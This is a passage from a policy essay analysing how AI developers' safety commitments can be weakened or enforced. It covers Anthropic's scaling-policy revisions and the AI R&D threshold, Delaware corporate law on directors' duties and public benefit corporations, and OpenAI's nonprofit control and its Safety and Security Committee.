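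Anthropic's main reason is that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. This is a collective-action problem, because each developer's sensible choice depends on what the others do. The public faces the combined risk from every developer's models, and a careful company that paused alone would lose revenue, access to the most advanced systems for its safety research, and influence over the industry's standards. Its pause could therefore leave the world worse off. According to TechTrenches, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

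When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its policy, it added that tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. This made it hard to persuade rivals or governments to act. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to put some of the future safeguards in place alone, and cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

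Much depends on how much influence a careful company loses when it slows down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes its strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers, pushing rivals to copy them. But in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that this still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) takes up this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks that by staying in the lead, Anthropic encourages others to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety, and that its standards are still too low to make this a good trade.

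Any developer can also make this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI can each sincerely cite the other's progress as a reason not to stop. The argument includes no level of danger at which a company should stop even if its competitors continue.

GovAI also objects that a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal that the danger was real, whereas a report admitting high risk is easier to ignore. It also worries that other companies might copy the retreat without adopting the new Risk Reports, which is realistic, since 11 companies had followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks. GovAI thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. And if only regulation can solve the problem, it argues, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

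Even so, GovAI came to view the rewrite more favorably. It had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy's escape clause made its commitment to pause conditional. If Anthropic had kept that commitment and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. GovAI prefers an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and it values the new reports on internal models.

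I find no serious flaw in that preference as a judgment about honesty.

However, a policy can accurately describe what a company will do without limiting its choices, and version 3.0 left fewer limits in place.

### A threshold arrives

The old policy set a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Karnofsky says people generally took the policy to require protecting a model's weights against state-backed attackers once the model reached that threshold. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without a pause, potentially lasting years, or restrictions with much the same effect. Version 3.0 made this protection a recommendation to the industry.

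Anthropic then revised the threshold twice more. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it much faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says it made this change because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The same version requires Anthropic to give the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, where previously all regular-clearance staff had to receive it.

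These definitions soon mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the last revision, although the catastrophic risk was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward "not crossed".

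On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its policy now called for detailed logging of AI development, ambitious security research, alignment assessments and externally reviewed Risk Reports, but not for a pause.

On November 30, Anthropic nonetheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it may extend the delay in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This is some evidence against the fear that pausing alone must ruin a company. But rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating that weekend and may have affected the price, and six weeks is much shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind. Anthropic chose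 the delay and can end it. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the current policy contains what remains of the commitment to delay. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and deployment until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it must match their protection, and delay if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to do so, but doesn't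 necessarily have to delay.

The promises to delay therefore apply only when Anthropic has a clear lead or when every competitor is careful. If Anthropic has two close rivals and one of them is careless, neither promise applies. A company also feels the most pressure to launch in this situation. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Other policies have clauses that do the opposite and let a developer relax its safeguards when rivals are careless. METR proposed such a clause in 2023, when Karnofsky was helping it develop the idea of these policies.

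| Policy | What sets off the clause | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2023 proposal | Rivals create unacceptable risks, and the developer has exhausted other ways to prevent them | Continue, if it tells its staff, its board and governments that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency" | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
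| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but keep them more protective than the rival's |

Anthropic's condition became much easier to meet between 2023 and 2024, because a rival no longer had to threaten an imminent catastrophe. OpenAI's condition is easier for outsiders to check because it depends on an actual release. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but that requires very little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

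Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser, because the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework bases its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's earlier release could keep a model below the threshold without an exception.

### The case for flexibility

Some early rules were worth dropping. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model showed a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that this level did not warrant those safeguards and made it a trigger for more testing instead. If the rule had been very hard to change, staff would have spent time on protections they considered unnecessary.

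Karnofsky argues more broadly that when a rule demands a lot of work for little safety, people try to satisfy its wording and come to resent safety work in general. He worries that the focus on stopping theft of model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security improvements. He thinks people should resist bad reasons for changing a good policy but shouldn't treat every revision as suspect.

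Karnofsky also argues that a policy can work even if the company is able to break it. Anthropic's staff built classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, largely because the policy made them a condition of launching. Many departments had to cooperate, and the written goal gave them a reason to. He doubts the company would have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

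A strict rule may also discourage a company from admitting that its models have reached a dangerous level. GovAI makes this point about Anthropic's old policy, under which such a finding could have led to a pause. The November announcement fits this explanation, since Anthropic declared the threshold met, based only on forecasts, once doing so would have much less serious consequences. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had also taken precautions under the old policy when its tests were unclear.

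These arguments support keeping technical details easy to revise. They give less reason to let management alone decide when a revision may weaken protection.

### Ways to make a policy harder to rewrite

The devices below raise different parts of the inequality. Anthropic's policy uses few of them for amendments.

| Device | What it raises | Amendments under version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | A, because the company loses sales while it waits | None |
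| Published change log | A and p, because critics can see what changed | Required |
| Supermajority | A, because more directors must agree | None specified |
| Second body's consent | A, because the company must persuade someone else | Consultation only |
| Contract with an outsider | L, because the outsider may claim damages | None specified |

A notice period prevents a company from changing a rule at the last minute. If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice of its May 2025 amendment, the old security standard would have applied until mid-July. The company would have had to meet it, postpone the launch or openly break the policy. But a company that plans ahead can give notice before anyone knows which model will benefit, and critics can object during the 60 days but can't block the change. A notice period also delays improvements unless it covers only changes that weaken the rules.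 Someone must then decide which changes those are, and Anthropic could have called its amendment a clarification.

Change logs stop a company from quietly weakening a rule, and Anthropic's are fairly good. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target dates of its safety goals, so readers can check whether the company met them. But logs are least helpful when a company rewrites a whole policy at once. In May 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. A log of the wording also misses changes in how the company applies it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

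A supermajority requirement lets a minority of directors block an amendment. The trustees can choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. Under a simple majority, the other three need only one of those four to pass a change, but if the rule required five votes, they would need two. This helps only if the directors disagree, and they may not if all seven hear the same forecast of lost sales from the same executives. Anyone who can replace a director can also change the vote count, and the requirement offers little protection if a simple majority can repeal it.

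Requiring a second body's consent protects against a board that has already made up its mind. The LTBT must already approve the choice of outside reviewers and any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. But the policy that grants these powers lets the board amend it after only consulting the trustees, so the board could remove the powers without the trustees' approval. The trustees might respond by replacing directors, but that is slower and more drastic than refusing consent. Even a firm consent rule fails if the second body lacks the expertise to question managers or depends on them for information.

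A contract can bind a company more firmly than its own policy, because the company normally cannot rewrite a contract alone. Suppose Tarn agrees to pay a large customer $1 billion if Tarn launches its new model before an independent tester approves the filter. If the customer is 90% likely to find out and collect, launching early costs Tarn $900 million on average, which is more than the $500 million it would gain. Tarn could not cancel the debt by amending its own policy. But the customer may also want the new model and agree to waive the payment.

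Agreements with safety evaluators usually cover access and publication, not the power to block a launch. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that important evidence was missing, but it could not delay a model's release.

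## What does corporate law let a board do for safety?

Delaware law gives the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic wide freedom to hold back a dangerous model, and nearly as much freedom to release one.

### Courts rarely second-guess directors

When a stockholder challenges a board's decision, Delaware courts start from the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed the decision was good for the company. Unless the stockholder rebuts this presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise.

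The rule can protect very poor decisions. Block, a payments company led by Jack Dorsey, agreed to pay $306 million for the music-streaming service TIDAL. A committee of Block's directors approved the deal despite having learned that TIDAL was failing financially and faced a criminal investigation, and that no manager except Dorsey supported the purchase. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, said the deal was by all accounts "a terrible business decision", but it dismissed the stockholder suit because a board with an independent majority is free to make such a decision in good faith.

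Suppose the board of Tarn, the hypothetical developer, delays its launch after the failed filter test and gives up $500 million. A stockholder who sued would have to show that most of the directors had a personal stake, failed to inform themselves or acted in bad faith. Showing that they overestimated the danger would not be enough. The directors could also plausibly argue that a disaster would have cost the stockholders far more than the delay.

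In an ordinary corporation, a board that openly sacrificed profit for humanity, with no conceivable benefit to stockholders, could lose in court. In *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed directors to consider other people's interests if doing so also benefits stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a defensive measure that Craigslist's controlling stockholders had adopted to protect the site's public-service culture, because they had not tied it to the company's value. A safety delay, however, nearly always has some conceivable benefit to stockholders.

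The same presumption would protect Tarn's directors if they read about the failed test and approved the launch. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* also lets them rely in good faith on reports from officers, staff and carefully chosen experts. Directors who accept an optimistic briefing from executives eager to launch are therefore fairly safe from liability. They are free to ask harder questions, but the law seldom punishes them for not doing so.

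Directors can also dismiss a successful chief executive. In 2026 a Delaware court upheld the dismissal of the head of Demoulas Super Markets, which runs the Market Basket chain. The court accepted that he ran the business well, but found that the directors had rationally concluded that his long resistance to their oversight and his refusal to compromise with his sisters threatened the company. The business judgment rule protected that conclusion. A board could presumably also dismiss a chief executive who kept safety findings from it.

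### The duty to find out

Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight, which is meant to stop them from escaping blame by learning as little as possible. The Court of Chancery set out the duty in *Caremark* (1996). Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court said that directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

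Both count as bad faith, and so as disloyalty to the company. Bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness, even gross carelessness. The distinction matters because a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

The best-known successful claim is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a stockholder's suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In 2015 the company recalled all its products after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that killed three people. Chief Justice Strine (2019) let the suit go ahead. According to the complaint, managers received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings do not mention them. The board did hear that an outside sanitation audit "went well". It had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss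 it and no rule that managers must report problems.

The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. Strine held that this showed only what managers were doing. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream, so the board had to make its own effort to monitor it.

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the court found the plaintiffs had adequately pleaded that the board set up no safety oversight before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the first and the second. In the settlement that followed, Boeing received $237.5 million and created a board committee on aerospace safety, with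 regular reports from management. It also agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise and to separate the roles of chief executive and chair.

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Stockholders sued again, and this time they lost. Judge Morgan Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, found that the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting and that its new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The stockholders listed supposed red flags from the board's own papers over 95 pages, but Zurn considered most of them routine reports of risks that managers were already addressing.

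In some of those reports, managers told directors in 2023 that workers were still certifying production steps incorrectly, and that extensive efforts to stop this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn reasoned that because managers were working on this ongoing problem, the board had no clear duty to step in. The reforms from the first settlement thus helped defeat the second suit, although they had not prevented the accident. The duty makes directors more likely to hear about dangers, but leaves them largely free to decide how to respond.

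### Why directors seldom pay

A stockholder faces several obstacles before trial. The claim belongs to the company, which suffered the loss, so the stockholder must ask the board to sue or show that too many directors are unable to consider the request impartially. In the Blue Bell case, a separate claim against two executives depended on how many directors could not be impartial. The plaintiff needed eight, and the lower court found seven. The Supreme Court added an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

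The stockholder also needs detailed facts about what the board knew, usually from company records. If the claim is that the board ignored warnings, the warnings must be closely connected to the harm. Boeing's directors had heard about tools and debris left in aircraft, but the plaintiffs did not show that either had contributed to the door plug accident.

Zurn also distinguishes legal risk, the danger that the company will break the law, from business risk, which comes with the company's ordinary plans. Directors may not knowingly break the law, but weighing business risk is central to their job. In an earlier Delaware opinion that Zurn quotes, the court could find no case that imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk.

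### What an AI developer's board might have to do

It is uncertain how a court would apply these cases to an AI developer. Models are as central to OpenAI and Anthropic as ice cream was to Blue Bell, so a judge could well regard model safety as mission critical. A prudent board would discuss safety on a fixed schedule, assign it to a committee, require managers to report serious findings, including failed tests, and record its own questions and the answers. A safety framework and staff reviewers would not be enough, just as Blue Bell's manuals and audits were not.

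OpenAI and Anthropic seem to do more than Blue Bell did. But OpenAI's managers, unlike Anthropic's, have no clear duty to send directors bad news they have not asked for. Blue Bell had a similar problem, because its managers chose what the directors heard. OpenAI's independent directors learned by chance of unreviewed GPT-4 tests in India. Those tests would be a very weak basis for a lawsuit, but they gave the board good reason to change how it got information.

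The distinction between legal and business risk is probably the greater obstacle. If no law forbids Tarn from releasing its model with a weak filter, a court may treat the release as a business risk, even if thousands of people could die. Breaking a voluntary safety policy is not in itself illegal. The directors could still be liable if they had no system for learning about such dangers, but probably not if they learned of the dangers and made a bad decision.

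If a statute requires the filter, Delaware law does not let directors knowingly omit it, even if the profit would outweigh the punishment. The previous section's comparison of costs and gains treated that as a choice a company might make. Zurn cites *Massey Energy* (2011), in which the plaintiffs alleged that a mining company's chief executive had knowingly flouted safety laws to cut costs. The court held that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly making it profit from breaking the law. Tarn's directors could therefore face personal liability for a launch they knew was illegal, even if the company came out ahead after paying the fine. A safety law can thus influence directors more than the size of its fines suggests, provided they know about the violation and someone can later prove it.

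### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors do not have to justify every safety measure by its benefit to stockholders. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate. If Tarn were a PBC, its board could delay its model solely because the model endangered strangers.

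But the statute gives no weights for this balance. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could reasonably decide that the medical benefits of a model outweighed its dangers, and it could also reasonably decide the opposite. (OpenAI's certificate narrows the choice on safety questions by telling directors to consider only the mission.)

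Under the statute, owning shares also does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest when balancing the interests, even though a launch might make those shares much more valuable. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Since a certificate can remove damages for mere carelessness, a director faces little financial risk from getting the balance wrong.

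Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce it. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. If Tarn were worth $500 billion, its stockholders would need $10 billion in shares to sue while it was private, but only $2 million once it was listed. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so many more of its investors can probably meet the threshold than a year ago. They might sue over too much caution as easily as too little.

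The public has no such right. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC's directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or of any interest the company's conduct affects. A person injured with the help of Tarn's model could perhaps sue the company under ordinary injury law, but could not sue its directors for failing to balance the interests. A practical reason for this rule is that a board might otherwise face claims both from patients who wanted a model released and from people who feared it. But the rule leaves the people whom the public benefit is supposed to help dependent on investors to enforce it.

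Outsiders may not learn how the company assesses itself. A PBC must report on its public benefit to its stockholders at least every two years, using standards that the board chooses. The statute does not require the company to publish the report or seek outside certification, though the certificate or bylaws can.

### Giving up the status

A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware required a two-thirds stockholder vote for this until 2020. The company now follows the usual procedure for amending its certificate. The board proposes the change, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the certificate requires more.

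Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has already given up a similar status under Nevada law. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that xAI had committed to a positive impact on society and the environment. The law required an outsider to assess its compliance every year, and required a public report. xAI took on the status in 2023 and dropped it in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites CNBC's reporting on state records. The change became widely known only in 2025.

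At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI over its departure from its founding purpose. The episode shows that a developer can adopt a public mission and abandon it within about a year, with hardly anyone outside noticing. It does not show how hard it would be to give up the status in Delaware, where the rules differ. A quiet exit would be harder for OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trustees choose most or all of the directors who would have to propose it.

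### How tightly can a board tie its own hands?

If a board wants its safety rules to remain in force even after its views or its directors change, it needs to put them in a form it cannot amend alone.

| Where the rule is | Who can change it | Who can usually enforce it in court |
|---|---|---|
| Board policy | A majority of the board | Nobody, unless another law or contract applies |
| Bylaws | The stockholders, and the board if the certificate allows | Stockholders |
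| Certificate of incorporation | The board and the stockholders together | Stockholders |
| Contract with a stockholder | The company and that stockholder | That stockholder |

The certificate is the strongest of these. Section 141(a) of the Delaware statute, which puts the board in charge by default, lets the certificate limit the board's powers or transfer some of its powers and duties to other people. Tarn's certificate could therefore require an independent panel's approval before Tarn releases any model above a certain capability level, or give the panel the release decision. The panel would then probably also take on legal duties, which might make qualified experts reluctant to join.

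Tarn's directors could not remove this clause without stockholder approval. But stockholders who want a launch may approve its removal, so the clause would need further protection, such as a supermajority requirement or the consent of a special class of shares. The Delaware Code also allows a certificate to give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and to give those directors more than one vote each. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic gives its trustees power over the board through a special class of shares.

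A board committee is a much weaker safeguard. The board can delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, but if it created the committee by resolution, it can normally abolish it the same way.

There may also be an unusual way to enforce a limit in the certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, stockholders can ask a court to stop a company from doing something it has no power to do, and the state's Attorney General can seek to stop "unauthorized business". If Tarn's certificate flatly denied the company the power to release a model without the panel's approval, the Attorney General might be able to intervene on the public's behalf. It is doubtful that a court would treat an approval requirement as a limit on the company's power, but clear wording in the certificate would make this more likely.

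Contracts are more flexible, but until recently their legal status was unclear. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed that its board would get the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking many kinds of action. A pension fund challenged the agreement in 2023. In 2024 Judge J. Travis Laster ruled that the main restrictions violated section 141(a) because they took decisions away from the board and were not in the certificate. Many companies had similar agreements, but Laster held that a common practice could not override the statute.

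The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which lets a company give such rights to its stockholders by contract, as Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* recounts. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the fund had sued too late. According to Reed Smith's *Moelis reversed*, the court reasoned that the agreement was open to challenge but not void from the start, since the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its certificate. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the restrictions were valid and avoided addressing the new section in substance.

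Section 141(a) still makes the board the default decision-maker, but section 122(18) now allows a large exception by contract. As of July 2026, the Delaware Code let a company promise a current or future stockholder that it would not take a specified action, or would first get the consent of a specified person or body. For example, an investor could put $5 billion into Tarn on condition that an independent tester approve each major model before launch. If Tarn launched a model without approval, the investor could sue.

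The exception has limits that matter for safety. The contract cannot contradict the certificate, so a certificate that gave the chief executive sole authority over launches could make the promise unenforceable. Section 122(18) covers agreements with stockholders, so it does not clearly help a charity or evaluator that owns no shares. An investor who wants the launch can also waive the condition, as can any other party to a contract with Tarn.

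### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has no separate body with power to protect its mission. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and a parent company can replace the directors of a subsidiary it wholly owns. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing to such a structure.

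Google refused to give DeepMind's leaders the legal protection they asked for, even though DeepMind had some of the world's most sought-after researchers and no particular release was yet in dispute. An owner has little reason to give away control of a valuable business, and the founders had already sold the shares that would have let them insist. Anthropic's founders set up their trust while they still controlled the company, when doing so was probably much easier.

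Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls most of the stockholder votes through shares that carry extra voting rights. The Delaware courts described the effect in a case about an earlier plan to issue non-voting shares. The plan required a change to the company's certificate of incorporation, and Zuckerberg's votes alone were enough for stockholder approval. Only the board could block the plan, and a stockholder with most of the votes can normally replace the board.

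Founder control can favor caution as well as speed. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year and ignore investors who complained, which few chief executives could do. Meta's directors would still owe their legal duties to the company. But if Zuckerberg wanted to launch, the directors could refuse only until he replaced them.

### Does legal power decide the outcome?

The law therefore gives a willing board ample room to put safety first. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that unusual corporate structures cannot reliably restrain the profit motive, because companies still depend on the people who supply their money and talent. In November, Kevin Frazier and Tallarita discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

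The OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman is good evidence for Tallarita's view, because staff and investors undid it without a court's help. Similarly, when Demoulas Super Markets dismissed its chief executive in 2014, employees walked out, customers stayed away, and he returned after buying out the relatives who opposed him. His second dismissal, which the court upheld, had the support of his sisters, who own most of the company. A board seems much more likely to prevail if the owners support it. AI researchers are also harder to replace than supermarket workers, and can take their expertise to a rival.

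Investors and employees do not always push for a faster release, however. Anthropic's shares rose after its November delay, which may suggest that some investors favor caution. Some employees join a developer because of its safety promises and might resign if it broke them. Directors who want to delay a model can try to win the support of these investors and employees before a crisis, which OpenAI's board did not manage to do in 2023.

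If the directors of a public benefit corporation give in to pressure and approve a dangerous launch, they cannot truthfully claim that their duty to stockholders forced them to, because the law allowed them to refuse.

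## How much control does OpenAI's nonprofit have over safety decisions?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's commercial company. It appoints the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop a model's release. The nonprofit had broader legal powers in November 2023 than it has now, but when it dismissed the chief executive that month, it still could not make the dismissal last.

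### The dismissal of November 2023

At that time the nonprofit's board had direct authority over the business. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, calls this "management-level" control. Stokel-Walker recounts that on November 17 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples, so employees and investors had no specific charge to weigh against their confidence in him.

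More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. The investors could not vote the directors out, and no court questioned the dismissal. But if the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost nobody to do its research, while the same people carried on at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who still thought the dismissal was right therefore had a good reason to give way for the sake of the mission.

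The dispute was about trust, so it is hard to predict how employees would react if directors halted a dangerous model and showed them the evidence. Some might well side with the board. But dismissing the chief executive is a drastic way to influence a release, and directors who have no milder option will rarely act.

In 2024, OpenAI created a milder option, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). According to OpenAI, Altman was still a member when Carnegie Mellon machine-learning professor Zico Kolter joined. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee. Kolter would chair it, and Altman was not listed as a member. The other members would be Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

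### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The commercial company would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could both object to OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a Delaware nonprofit exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including OpenAI's. After both offices pressed the company, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025, the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring, on conditions that Not For Private Gain counts as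 20 concessions.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. OpenAI therefore cannot simply drop these commitments, unlike most of the promises in its Preparedness Framework.

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N common stock. While it holds these shares, only the Foundation can appoint directors of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines, sell major assets or issue most kinds of shares that can vote in director elections.

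According to Not For Private Gain, stockholders as well as the Foundation can remove directors, but stockholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With nine directors, the limit is three. Investors could use this power to threaten a cautious director. But if every share carried one vote and the Foundation used its original 26% stake to oppose the removal, about 90% of the other votes would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

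Undoing these arrangements would usually require the Foundation's agreement:

| Change | Who must agree | What California's attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|
| A new mission for the company | The Foundation | 21 days' notice |
| A change of control | The Foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Weaker Class N rights | The Foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Weaker powers for the SSC | The Foundation | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
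| An end to the memorandum | The Foundation and the attorney general | A right to refuse |

The attorney general has a veto only over the change in the last row. In the first three cases, the office has 21 days to study the change, with help from experts paid by the Foundation, and can go to court if it objects. The list of changes subject to this 21-day review does not expressly include deleting the clause that makes directors consider only the mission on safety questions, but doing so would probably breach the memorandum.

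The Foundation can also give up its Class N stock if its board decides to. The arrangement therefore depends on its directors being willing to refuse consent, and most of them also sit on the board that would request it.

### Only the mission counts

OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation uses section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate statute to limit what its directors may consider. On "safety and security issues", they may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This is much stricter than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests.

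But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Either delaying a model or releasing it quickly can serve this mission. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, had adopted the same rule and mission. Its chief executive could not argue for a launch on the grounds that a delay would cost stockholders $500 million, but could argue that the model would help doctors, or that Tarn needs the $500 million to stay at the frontier and make AI safer. A director could honestly accept either of these arguments, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a director secretly cared more about the share price.

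The wording of the mission has also caused concern. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured. This may matter less legally than it seems to, because the memorandum preserves the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology".

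The Foundation also has financial reasons to want OpenAI to grow rapidly. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise from the 2025 valuation would make OpenAI worth roughly $5 trillion. *Not For Private Gain* warns that this could bias the SSC toward releasing models. The mission-only rule should stop SSC members from considering the Foundation's gains as a stockholder. But they might still consider what the money could do, since the Foundation plans to spend some of it on curing diseases, which plausibly benefits humanity.

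### What the committee can stop

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, not of the commercial company. The California Attorney General obtained a commitment that the SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The SSC can therefore stop a launch without showing that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework, which is an advantage because the framework's standard is loose. The SSC's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as the directors, including any further material they receive on safety and security.

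It is less clear whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent for every release. The memorandum promises a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice". OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether every release requires the committee's approval or the committee only has a veto.

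The committee's remit covers model development as well as deployment, so on paper it can require safeguards for training, testing and internal use before anyone proposes a public launch.

### The pledge to stop competing

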